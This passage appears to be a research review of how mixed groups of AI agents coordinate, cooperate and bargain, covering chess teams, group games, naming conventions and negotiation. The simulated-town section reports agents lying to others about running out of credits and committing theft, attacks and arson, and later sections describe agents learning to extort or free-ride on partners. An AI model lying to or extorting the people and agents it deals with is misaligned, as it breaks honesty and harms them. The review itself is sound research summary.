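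In one chess experiment, Maia and Leela each recommended a move on every turn, and neither received any information about the other. If they agreed, the team played that move. If they disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between their moves. The team played against Stockfish, set to a suitable strength. Each test was 1,000 games from 500 opening positions, and a draw counted as half a win.

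The first test used a version of Leela slightly weaker than the 1900-rated Maia. The table shows the scores.

| Player or team | Score |
|---|---|
| **Leela alone** | 35.2% |
| **Maia alone** | 40.0% |
| **Team with an expert manager, shallow search** | 47.8% |
| **Team with an expert manager, best result** | 50.1% |
| **Team with a trained manager** | 54.4% |
| **Team with an "oracle" manager** | 79.9% |

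Choosing at random gave a score between those of the two players, so mixing their moves wasn't enough to improve on both.

The expert manager was a newer version of Stockfish, which picked whichever of the two recommendations it rated higher. Letting it search more deeply made little difference. At its deepest setting, it would have scored 94% against the opponent by choosing its own moves, but as manager it never raised the team's score much above 50%. Shoresh and Loewenstein think it overestimated its team because it evaluated each recommendation as if it would play the rest of the game itself. Leela makes the same mistake when it leads a team in the coin-flip game.

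To train the other manager, the researchers collected positions in which Maia and Leela disagreed. From each position, they played the game out twice, once after Maia's move and once after Leela's, with the current manager making all later choices. They trained the next manager on the results. The manager was given only the board, not the two recommended moves, so it had to learn which positions suited which player. The researchers found no sign that it was internally predicting the players' moves. It tended to choose Maia later in the game and when the opponent had fewer pieces left, but no single one of the 15 features they measured explained its choices well.

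The oracle could simulate Maia, Leela and the opponent. When Maia and Leela disagreed, it played out one possible game after each recommendation and chose the move that led to the better result. Shoresh and Loewenstein take its score of 79.9% as evidence that the partners could gain far more from each other than they did under the other managers. But some of the oracle's advantage may have come from foreseeing this particular opponent's mistakes, which a manager in a real game couldn't do so reliably.

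### When the gap widens

The gains shrank as Leela got stronger. In three more tests, the researchers kept the same Maia, used successively stronger versions of Leela, and strengthened the opponent to match. In the first, the expert and the trained manager still improved on Leela alone, and the expert now did better than the trained manager. In the other two, neither manager's team did better than Leela alone. The oracle's team still did, though the oracle rarely chose the weaker player's move.

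If Maia can help in only a few positions, a manager has few useful examples to learn from, and each time it wrongly chooses Maia's move, it gives up a stronger one. The experiment therefore shows only that a humanlike partner could probably help a far stronger agent at some moments, not that it does so in practice.

The coin-flip game tests something different, because the weaker partner's moves affect the stronger player even if it ignores them. An agent that takes its partner into account can therefore be valuable even if the weaker partner never has a better idea.

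### Does Maia stay humanlike in Leela's positions?

Like any clone, Maia may behave oddly in unfamiliar situations, and Leela can lead it into positions people rarely reach. Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for signs that this had made Maia less humanlike. They had the team choose at random between Maia's and Leela's recommendations and collected 10,000 cases where the two disagreed. They then checked whether Maia's moves showed biases that chess writers have described in people.

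Maia showed most of the tendencies attributed to human players. It recommended captures, checks and castling more often than Leela did, and moves along the edges of the board less often. People are also said to overlook backward moves, but Maia played them no less often than Leela did.

This is reassuring but fairly weak evidence. The test compared Maia with Leela, not with people facing the same positions, so it shows that Maia kept some human tendencies but not that it still predicted human moves accurately. For instance, a player could capture too often and still choose captures that no person would consider. The positions also came from teams that chose at random, and an agent that deliberately steers the game could take Maia further from its training data.

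### Shared control without an opponent

*Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) applies the coin-flip idea to school mathematics problems, where there is no opposing team to trick. Two language models write an answer together, and a coin toss decides which one writes each word. The stronger model, the senior, learns from the answers that turn out to be correct, while the weaker model, the junior, stays fixed.

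In one experiment, the senior had already trained on this type of problem and used a special notation for its calculations. It solved 39% of the test problems, compared with 24% for the junior, which didn't use the notation. Within 20 training updates, the senior's use of the notation fell from 99% to 0%. The junior's failures were enough to cause this, without the researchers specifying what to change. The senior's accuracy when working alone stayed above the junior's.

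*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* repeats the experiment with competition mathematics and a newer model, whose original version serves as the junior. During training, the coin toss happens at each word, because if it happened only between sentences, the senior could avoid handing over by never ending a sentence. In the tests, the two models took turns writing whole steps of reasoning, and the score was the chance of solving a problem at least once in four attempts. A senior trained in the ordinary way kept 94.3% of its solo score when it shared the work. A senior trained with the junior kept 99.8%, and its solo score was about the same as the ordinary senior's. The penalty described earlier for departing from the junior's style had not improved handoffs.

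The handoffs may have improved because the senior learned to correct the junior's errors or to do the difficult parts itself, so the improvement doesn't prove that the junior understood the senior's reasoning. It can't have come from tricking an opponent, because the task has none.

### A known partner with the same goal

Hamade and colleagues' agents worked with a partner whose program was available in advance and never changed. An agent with an unfamiliar partner would first have to infer how that partner plays, and a person's play can also improve or get worse during a game.

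The original Maia models are poorly suited to following such changes because each rating band has a separately trained network. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) found that the models could predict a good move at one level, a serious mistake at the next, and a good move again at the level after. The predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in only 1% of a random sample of positions. The paper's replacement, a single network that takes both players' ratings into account, raised this to 27%.

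*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newest version, Maia-3, predicts 57.1% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for the original models on the same test. The same network design added more than 100 rating points to Leela. Strong engines can therefore use better models of their human partners, but their lead over those partners is also growing.

Partners in team chess win or lose together, so an agent that can predict a weaker partner's mistakes has no reason to exploit them. It might do so if the two had to divide a prize.

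People may also care about which part of the work they get. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had 21 members of a chess club play hand-and-brain chess with a 1500-rated Maia as their partner. On each turn, the player could choose to name the piece or make the move. Many felt that naming the piece gave them more control, and their choice of role sometimes depended on how good they thought their partner was. In Hamade and colleagues' version, the strong engine always names the piece, and a person in Maia's place might object to that.

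## How do mixed groups of language-model agents behave?

A language model that writes like a person may still coordinate very differently, as DeepSeek-R1's poor Hanabi scores suggest. In several 2026 experiments, researchers gave models tasks that people had already done, so the models can be compared directly with people.

### Correcting too much

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares language models with humans in a game called Group Binary Search. Each player picks a number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The players can't communicate or see each other's choices. After each round, they all learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in half of the games also by how much. They have 15 rounds to find the target. The human results come from a 2011 experiment with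 groups of 2 to 17 people.

The hard part is deciding who should respond to an error. If two players' total is 20 too high and each subtracts 20, the total becomes 20 too low. They would hit the target if each subtracted 10, or if one subtracted 20 and the other made no change.

Maini and colleagues measured how much a group's total changed for each unit of error. A slope of −1 would correct the error exactly. Human groups averaged −0.77 and model groups −1.39. If these averages held in every round, a human group that was 30 too high would next be 7 too high, while a model group would be 12 too low. Both errors would keep shrinking, but the model group's error would shrink more slowly and alternate between too high and too low.

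People also changed their numbers less often as they got closer to the target. In groups of 10 or more, 19% of the players kept the same number for an entire game with numerical feedback, which left fewer people to coordinate. No model did this. Constant switching near the target can lose the game. If a group of two is 1 too high and both players subtract 1, the group will be 1 too low, and it can go back and forth until the rounds run out. DeepSeek-V3's failures in small groups fit this pattern, as they ended only 1.23 away from the target on average.

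The table shows the percentage of games each kind of group solved. The single-model rows come from prompts that didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning.

| Players | 2–3 players, size of error given | 2–3 players, direction only | 10–17 players, size of error given | 10–17 players, direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 98% | 86% | 50% | 35% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 70% | 93% | 5% | 10% |
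| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 64% | 70% | 30% | 40% |
| **Llama 3.3** | 41% | 68% | 0% | 30% |
| **All three models mixed** | 14% | 80% | 0% | 20% |

The mixed groups did about as well as the others when the players knew only the direction of the error, but when the players knew its size, the mixed groups did worse in small games than groups of any single model. A likely reason is that copies of one model can succeed by all making the same correction, whereas a mixed group can't rely on its members dividing the error in the same way. Groups of four to seven Gemini copies solved 28% of their games with numerical feedback, always in exactly two rounds. This would happen if each copy corrected an equal share of the error and the shares were whole numbers.

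Step-by-step reasoning helped some models a great deal. DeepSeek-V3 and its successor V3.1-Terminus solved at least 98% of the small-group games with numerical feedback when they used it. They solved as many as people did but still switched far more often than people. Most models also didn't get faster over a session, unlike people.

Training can change the habit of switching. Maini and colleagues rewarded another model, Qwen2.5-14B, for repeating its previous number and giving a sensible reason. Its chance of repeating the number rose from almost zero to almost 100%. Groups often solved the most games when that chance was intermediate, since a group can't correct anything if no agent changes its number. Newer versions have replaced all the models in this study.

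### Compromise without reciprocity

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared 800 agents with 764 people in a task about shared risk. Players chose among nine locations, and those with higher rewards carried a higher risk of attack by a predator. They chose first alone and then in pairs, where the midpoint of the two choices determined the outcome for both players. The agents were prompted to be cautious, neutral or bold, and all ran on Llama 3.3, a model that Meta has since replaced.

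In pairs, the cautious agents became bolder and the bold ones more cautious, as people did. These shifts were concessions, because a player who wanted only its own favourite location would move away from its partner to pull the midpoint back.

However, the agents reached their compromise differently from people. People moved further when the gap between them and their partner was large, and this effect was about five times as strong as in the agents. People also responded to their partner's latest move, while the agents showed no detectable response. Among the agents, the cautious partner conceded more, whereas among people the bold partner did.

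*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) points to the same weakness in a different game. People cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when their partners changed. This makes sense because someone you will meet again is more likely to return a favour. None of the models showed a comparable drop. Qwen cooperated in every round in both conditions, and Phi cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one.

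A person who concedes something to such a model, hoping for something in return, could easily be disappointed. Okada and colleagues paired agents only with each other, so they didn't test this.

### Human averages, unfamiliar individuals

Groups of models can match human averages without containing humanlike individuals. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large human experiment in which players were connected in a network. Each round, every player made a single choice to cooperate or defect with all their neighbours. Two neighbours got 7 points each if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 points and the cooperator got nothing.

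The researchers tried nine models on a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and continued with Llama 4 because its average cooperation rate was closest to the human one. As with people, cooperation among its agents fell at first and then levelled off. But cooperation rates on the grid varied much more between individual people, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points compared with 7 for the agents. On a second network, where some players had many more neighbours than others, the spread was nearly the same, at 16 points for people and 15 for agents.

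The agents also reacted to their neighbours differently from humans. Among agents on the grid that had just defected, the relation between their neighbours' cooperation and their own next choice was the opposite of the one in humans. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random brought some statistics closer to the human data, but the remaining agents still didn't follow human rules.

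The team picked Llama 4 for its average, so the match in averages is less impressive than it looks. The mismatch in individual behaviour is more informative, and it matters to anyone who uses language models as stand-ins for people. An agent that practised with these players could learn how often people cooperate overall and still be unprepared for someone who almost always or almost never cooperates.

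*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found a similar gap over time. In a game about sharing money, eight of eleven open-weight models made humanlike contributions in the first round, but none matched human contributions by the end. Small details of the prompt could also have large effects. Listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

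Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) argue in *Same Method, Different Task* that the models' original training is the cause. A person who cooperates only when others do is protecting their own earnings. A model learns to predict what such people write, but has no earnings to protect while it learns. It can therefore reproduce a typical pattern of cooperation without the motive that makes individuals differ.

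The experiment by Downes and colleagues provides only weak support. None of its 540 agents, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro, behaved as a free-rider, while about 30% of people do in comparable tests. But as they acknowledge, a programming choice meant that no agent's decisions affected anyone else, so there was nothing to free-ride on. A simpler explanation for the uniformity is that copies of one model with nearly identical prompts have little to make them differ.

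### The missing experiment

The most direct test would pair a model trained to choose as people do with one trained on rewards. Centaur could be the humanlike partner. *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (2026) describes it as a model fine-tuned on the Psych-101 dataset to predict and simulate human behaviour. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Centaur's developers report that it reproduces the variety of human strategies in a two-step decision task. This is encouraging because ordinary models behave so uniformly, but people do the task alone, so it doesn't test coordination.

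No published experiment seems to have paired Centaur, or any other model fine-tuned on human choices, with a reward-trained agent. The available experiments mix ordinary language models that differ in size, developer or training.

### Contributors and free-riders

The closest substitute for a group of humanlike and non-humanlike agents is a group that mixes reasoning models with models that answer immediately. Developers use additional reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to work through a problem before answering, so these models have usually moved further from imitating human text than the models that answer immediately.

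In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested both kinds of agent in a public-goods game. Four players each have 100 points to keep or put into a common pot. The game doubles the pot and divides it equally, so every contribution of 100 returns 50 to each player. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200, but if one player keeps their points, that player ends up with 250 and the others with 150. Whatever the others do, a player gains 50 points by keeping their 100, but the group's total falls by 100.

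The table shows how often models contributed when they played once.

| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1)** | 96% | 20% |
| **Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking)** | 100% | 2% |
| **DeepSeek (V3, R1)** | 23% | 0% |
| **Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on)** | 99% | 93% |

Li and Shirado then had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds in groups of four, with every possible mix of the two models. The two models became more alike as they played. GPT-4o's contributions fell over time, especially in groups with several o1s, and o1's rose by a smaller amount. In groups with two of each, 57.5% of the players contributed at the start and fewer than half did by the end.

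Within a mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it profited from GPT-4o's contributions. But average group earnings fell as the number of o1 agents rose, from 3,932 points with none to 740 with four. Selecting agents by their earnings within a mixed group would therefore favor o1 and produce a population that earns less.

GPT-4o and o1 are imperfect examples of a humanlike agent and a reward-trained one. GPT-4o contributed far more reliably than people, who typically start by contributing about half of what they have. o1's selfishness may not come from its extra training. When Li and Shirado told GPT-4o to reason in 15 steps before deciding, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33% with no change in training. Claude's reasoning mode, however, made little difference.

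In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), the players could also join an institution that punished free-riders. Reasoning models joined less often, contributed less and earned less than conventional ones. Downes and colleagues suggest that reasoning pushes models towards whatever the stated payoffs reward, which would make them more cooperative in games that reward cooperation. They cite a study of reputation games in which reasoning models followed the incentives more closely. This explanation seems to fit the evidence better than the idea that reasoning makes models greedy in general. However, all the models in the table are now obsolete, and newer ones may weigh the group's interests differently.

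A model's success also depends on which other models are in the population. *CoopEval* (2026) simulates populations in which better-performing models gradually replace worse ones. In one example that began with equal shares of each model, other models eventually replaced GPT-4o, Qwen-30B and a version of Gemini. Qwen-30B did relatively worse as the mix of models changed. None of these public-goods experiments let the players negotiate, and negotiation could change the results considerably.

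### Whose convention prevails?

Conventions are easier to study when no player gains by exploiting another. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested populations of 24 copies of one model, which met in random pairs. Each agent in a pair chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if the two choices matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five meetings. The prompts didn't mention a wider group, yet every population settled on a single letter. Populations of three of the four models tested did so within about 15 rounds.

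The team also added agents that always used a new name. Like frozen human clones, these agents influence others but never adapt. The switching threshold worked out earlier is one half for two equally good conventions, but a much smaller minority can still overturn a convention because each agent sees only a few partners.

Suppose every ordinary agent uses whichever of two names most of its last five partners used. Let c be the proportion of committed agents and x the proportion of all agents using the new name. The chance that at least three of five partners used the new name is:

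f(x) = 10x³(1 − x)² + 5x⁴(1 − x) + x⁵

The population settles when:

x = c + (1 − c)f(x)

If 10% of the agents are committed, use of the new name stalls at about 11%. If more than roughly 17% are committed, the only solution is for everyone to switch. A few agents meet several committed partners in a row and change their choice, which makes others more likely to change theirs.

In laboratory experiments with people, the tipping point, or the share of committed members needed to overturn a group's convention, is about 25%. In Ashery and colleagues' experiments with language models, it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name the agents were using. A Llama 3 population very easily gave up a name it tended to avoid, while a Llama 2 population kept its favourite until committed agents outnumbered the rest. The preference sometimes appeared only after the agents had interacted,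 so testing one agent alone wouldn't have revealed it. Newer models have since replaced all those tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Critics objected that the models might just be reproducing published experiments from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) cites these collective preferences and tipping points as evidence of real group dynamics.

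Bin Tareaf found that copies of a model agreed quickly when every agent saw the names in the same order, apparently because they shared a preference for certain names. When each agent saw its own shuffled list, seven of eight models still reached agreement but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth no longer did so reliably. Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled their lists, so the order of the names can't explain their results. But copies can still share a preference for particular letters. When the whole alphabet was available, their populations always chose "A". Agents in a mixed group would have fewer shared preferences to help them agree.

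In *Who Is the Influencer?* (October 2026), Minegishi, Feng and colleagues ran a naming game with different models in one population. They mixed eight copies each of a large, a medium and a small model from the same family, and filled each model's memory with its own meaningless five-letter label. In all seven families tested, the population most often ended up with the strongest model's label. With only two models, the population ended up with the stronger one's label in 67% of trials for GPT-5, 81% for Claude and 83% for Qwen 3.5.

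The stronger model's label was no better than the others, and the prompt offered no reward for agreeing. Minegishi and colleagues think that stronger models are more consistent. If most of the labels in a model's memory are the same, a stronger model is more likely to repeat that label, so its partners hear it more often. The researchers summarise this tendency as a weight, w. With two labels, their equation implies that label 1 spreads when its share of the population's choices exceeds:

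w₂ / (w₁ + w₂)

For Google's Gemma 4, the largest model had a weight of 3.44 and the smallest 2.52, so the largest model's label needs 42% of the choices to start spreading, while the smallest model's needs 58%. The formula has the same form as the earlier threshold for two conventions with different payoffs, but here the advantage comes from the agents that use the label. The population could just as easily adopt a worse convention if stronger models started with it.

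Strength seems to matter only when the gap is large. When three models of similar size from different families were mixed, their labels prevailed in 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, which is too close to an even split to identify a leader. The Claude population included Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which were among the newest models in any of these experiments, though Anthropic has already replaced both.

### Fifteen days in a simulated town

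These games are short and allow only a few actions. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer and less controlled experiment. Ten agents lived for 15 days in a simulated town with more than 40 locations. They could talk, trade, write and vote on laws, and they had over 120 tools, some of which worked only in particular places. Agents died if they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools for all three.

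The researchers compared four towns, each run on a different model, with a fifth that mixed all four models. All five towns had the same rules, roles and starting conditions. The table shows violations (thefts, attacks and arson) as a percentage of all actions.

| Model | Survivors among ten of its own kind | Violations among its own kind | Agents in the mixed town | Violations in the mixed town |
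|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 10 | 0.0% | 2 | 0.04% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 10 | 5.3% | 3 | 4.2% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 0 | 4.6% | 3 | 0.4% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 0 | 0.4% | 2 | 0.5% |

How well a group behaved did not determine whether it survived. The Gemini agents all survived despite constant attacks and arson, while the GPT-5-mini agents broke few rules but never cast a vote and died out. The Grok town was violent, and all its agents died within four days. The Claude agents committed no violence or theft, but at least 18 times they falsely told others that they had run out of credits.

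Only three agents survived in the mixed town. Its two Claude agents and three Gemini agents would all have lived if they had fared as their models did in single-model towns. At least two of these five died, so an agent's survival evidently depended on its neighbours or on luck as well as on its model. The mixed town also held the most votes, but only about half of the ballots cast were in favour, compared with 98% in the Claude town.

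Akkil and colleagues argue that agents adopt the norms of those around them. The main evidence is that Grok agents broke rules about a tenth as often in the mixed town as in a town of ten Groks. The three Grok agents in the mixed town committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions, compared with about 105 expected at the all-Grok town's rate. They attribute this to a majority that rarely broke the rules, although elsewhere they describe the same majority as breaking them often. Retaliation could also explain the difference, since one attack can lead to another in a town of ten Groks. The record of the all-Grok town is also short, covering only the few days before all its agents died.

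The changes for the other models are too small to support the argument. Claude's apparent increase consists of three violations in 8,168 actions. Gemini's rate varies widely between agents. Two of its three agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations, and the third committed only three. The two Claude agents told no confirmed lies in the mixed town, but they would have told only three or four at the Claude town's rate.

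There are also more general reasons for caution. Emergence AI ran the study on a platform it had built itself. Each town had only ten agents, and the published figures describe one representative run of each town. Akkil and colleagues say that repeated runs had similar overall outcomes but different numbers, and they don't treat the results as a ranking of models. They also used cheaper models instead of each developer's best, and newer versions have since replaced all four.

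The towns had no human residents or human comparison group, so the study can't show whether any model behaved as people would. It does give those overseeing agents a good reason to test them in mixed groups before relying on them there. Running the mixed town many times, with the models swapped between roles, would help separate the influence of neighbours from the effects of role and chance.

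## How do the two kinds of agent bargain?

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a bargaining problem as a game with several efficient equilibria, meaning that no other outcome would be better for both players, where the players disagree about which equilibrium is best. A buyer and a seller have this problem because neither gains anything without a deal, but each wants a different price. Drivers also need to agree on a side of the road, but this isn't a bargaining problem because they don't care which side they use.

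### Rules for dividing a gain

Suppose two players each choose B or S and get nothing unless they match. If both choose B, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 2, and if both choose S, the payoffs are reversed. They can choose between B and S by tossing a coin that both can see, which gives each an average of 2.5. Any impartial rule would recommend the coin toss.

Now change the payoffs to 4 and 1 for B, and 2 and 2 for S. Let q be the probability that the shared coin comes up B. The average payoffs are:

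V₁ = 4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q

V₂ = q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q

The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a deal. In this case both get nothing without a deal, so the product is (2 + 2q)(2 − q) = 4 + 2q − 2q², which is largest when q = ½. The egalitarian rule maximises the smaller of the two gains, and the utilitarian rule maximises their sum.

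| Rule | Chance of B | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | 50% | 3 | 1.5 |
| **Egalitarian** | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| **Utilitarian** | 100% | 4 | 1 |

An advantage of the Nash solution is that it doesn't depend on the units of the payoffs. If player 2's developer doubled all its rewards, the Nash solution would still be to toss a fair coin, but the egalitarian rule would switch from always choosing S to tossing the coin. This matters for reward-trained agents because their developers choose the scale of the rewards.

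Impartial rules exclude some efficient outcomes. Stastny and colleagues describe a game in which one equilibrium gives players 1 and 2 payoffs of 15 and 10, and another gives them 1 and 11. The second is efficient, since player 2 prefers it, but no impartial rule would choose it.

### Two fair agents in conflict

Stastny and colleagues trained agents that cooperate according to a chosen rule and punish partners that break it. Some agents maximised the total payoff, and others also gave weight to equality. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In bargaining problems they did slightly worse with partners that followed the same rule, and much worse with partners that followed a different one.

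In one of the games, a red and a blue agent move around a grid and collect two kinds of coin. They can take a cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and it is worth more to one of them. Each disagreement coin benefits only the agent of its colour. Always taking the cooperation coins gives the highest total. An egalitarian agent follows a rule that the player who gains less from those coins should sometimes take a disagreement coin to make up the difference. Its utilitarian partner treated some of these moves as cheating and punished them, although each agent was following an impartial rule.

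Agents can also clash without an explicit fairness rule. Stastny and colleagues tested a learning method called LOLA, in which each agent accounts for how its partner learns. In the repeated game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), different training runs settled on different outcomes, and agents from different runs then failed to coordinate.

All these agents knew each other's rewards, so they weren't mistaken about what their partners wanted. A humanlike agent that has learned from people what is fair could plausibly clash in the same way with an agent trained to maximise a total, but the experiments didn't test this because all their agents were trained on rewards.

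### An offer that only a copy would accept

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum, say 10 units. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder that wants only to maximise its own payoff should accept an offer of 1, since the alternative is 0. A proposer trained with copies of itself may therefore offer 1 and expect to keep 9.

People often reject such offers, as *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) notes. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes rejection as a costly punishment, because responders give up money to enforce a fairness norm. The table uses illustrative acceptance rates to show what happens if a humanlike responder has picked up this habit.

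| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average payoff | Responder's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **3** | 50% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| **5** | 100% | 5 | 5 |

The proposer that offers 1 gets a tenth of what it expected. Even if it cares only about itself, it does best here by offering an equal split. Offering 3 would be better only if the responder accepted it more than 5/7 of the time (about 71%).

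Real proposers behave much as they should according to this calculation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that people typically offer 40–50% of the sum. When the recipient can't refuse, people typically give only 20–30%, which suggests they offer more partly because they fear rejection.

In a mixed population, the best offer depends on how many responders are humanlike. Suppose a proportion s of responders accept anything and the rest behave as in the table. The proposer's average payoff is 0.9 + 8.1s for an offer of 1, 3.5 + 3.5s for an offer of 3, and 5 for an equal split. A proposer that can't tell the responders apart should offer 5 when s is below about 43%, 3 when s is between 43% and 57%, and 1 when s is higher.

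The mismatch does less harm when the roles are reversed. A humanlike proposer that offers 4 or 5 to a reward-trained responder gets a deal. The proposer keeps less than it could have, but the pair loses no money.

Reward training doesn't always produce a greedy proposer. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes simple reinforcement learners that take turns as proposer and responder. They generally reach quite fair divisions if they give enough weight to past experience and future rewards.

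Language models differ widely in how they bargain. In *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), models playing a version of the game in English opened with an average offer of about 43 out of 100, and 92% of games ended in agreement. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues found much harsher behaviour in a price negotiation with one offer and one reply, which is almost the same game. When two copies of GPT-5.1 knew exactly how much there was to divide, sellers that made the offer kept 97.3% of the gain in the deals they reached, while sellers that received the offer got 0.4%. With six messages instead of two, these shares were 74.5% and 32.6%.

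### Reading an opponent and extorting it

A proposer could do better if it learned during play what its partner would accept. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studies self-interested agents that learn to adapt in this way. They adapt "in-context", meaning they respond to what has happened in the current game without any change to their networks.

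The agents played 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player that cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Each player therefore gains 1 point if both cooperate and none if both defect.

Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs. Each program had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learners had to infer from the play which kind of opponent they faced. They came to cooperate with each other under both of the training methods that Weis and colleagues tried.

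To find out why, the researchers separated the process into stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the simple programs. It learned to recognise how its opponent was playing and switch to a best response within the same game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, pushing it to cooperate while cooperating less in return.
3. They trained two of these extorters against each other, and both became more cooperative.

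In a simplified example of extortion, the extorter always defects after its partner defects and cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates. Each time the partner cooperates, it loses 1 point and gets back an average of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 in the next round. An adaptable partner therefore does best by always cooperating, except in the last round. It then earns an average of 0.2 points per round, while the extorter earns 2 − 0.6 = 1.4.

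If both players use this strategy, each gains by cooperating more often, because the other returns more than half of the favours. In the experiment, the extorters first drew more cooperation from each other within single games, and further training then reinforced that cooperation.

Weis and colleagues also removed parts of the set-up. In one test, they told the learners at the start of each game which program they faced, or that they faced another learner. In the other, they removed the simple programs. Both tests ended in mutual defection. They argue that the learners no longer needed to infer who they were playing, so they didn't develop the adaptability that makes extortion possible. For one of the two training methods, the second test also replaced the data used for initial training, so it changed more than the opponents.

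With the other training method, pairs of extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to defection. The experiments were also limited to one game with two actions, and a program with random probabilities is a poor imitation of a person. If a reward-trained extorter met an adaptable humanlike agent that had never learned to push back, stage 2 would predict the result better than stage 3. In stage 2 with the other training method, the extorter earned about 1.25 points per round, more than it would have got from mutual cooperation.

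### What makes a language model a tough negotiator?

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, trained small Qwen3 models to haggle over prices, first by imitating negotiations between language models and then by reinforcement learning against a fixed, stronger model. Imitation roughly doubled the share of the gain from trade that the models captured, but they made fewer deals. Reinforcement learning restored the number of deals but lowered that share somewhat. These results are closer to the opposite of what the ultimatum game might suggest, that imitation makes agents fair and reward makes them greedy.

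Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to what the models learned at each stage. Cloning the records taught them to hold out for good terms. The reward encouraged them to close deals, and it was the same whether they sensibly walked away or accepted a bad price.

Cloning can also make an agent easy to exploit. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,049 games in which one agent asked for money and another, the holder, had $100 and instructions to keep as much as possible. As the holder, a Qwen3 model gave away 12% of its money. It gave away 84% after the researchers trained it on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant tries to persuade someone and almost never has to refuse a request. When they instead trained a smaller model to imitate two holders that never lost, its losses fell from 95% to 1%.

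Across all 15 agents in the main tournament, which agent was the holder accounted for 47% of the variation in the amount transferred, and which agent was the asker accounted for only 2%. Without the five most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%. The holders that lost least usually refused the first request. The asker appealed for one person in half the games and for a group in the other half, but this made almost no difference to the amounts given.

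*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar imbalance in simulated shopping. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, but changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament of five models, with 15,000 negotiations, the most successful model opened with an extreme price and then conceded gradually. It captured the largest share of the gains and made the most deals. Buyers that conceded quickly did worst on both measures. In an MIT competition with more than 180,000 negotiations, ruthless agents didn't do best, according to MIT Sloan. The two results may be compatible, since a firm negotiator can still be pleasant. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which describes the MIT competition, treats warmth and dominance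 as separate qualities that an agent can combine.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that models from different companies kept distinctive bargaining habits even when they could exchange only numerical offers. Removing written messages shifted the gains towards buyers for some OpenAI models and towards sellers for some Gemini models.

### When knowing more makes a deal worse

An agent that knows more about its partner can usually be more helpful in a coordination game, but when bargaining it can use the same knowledge to demand more.

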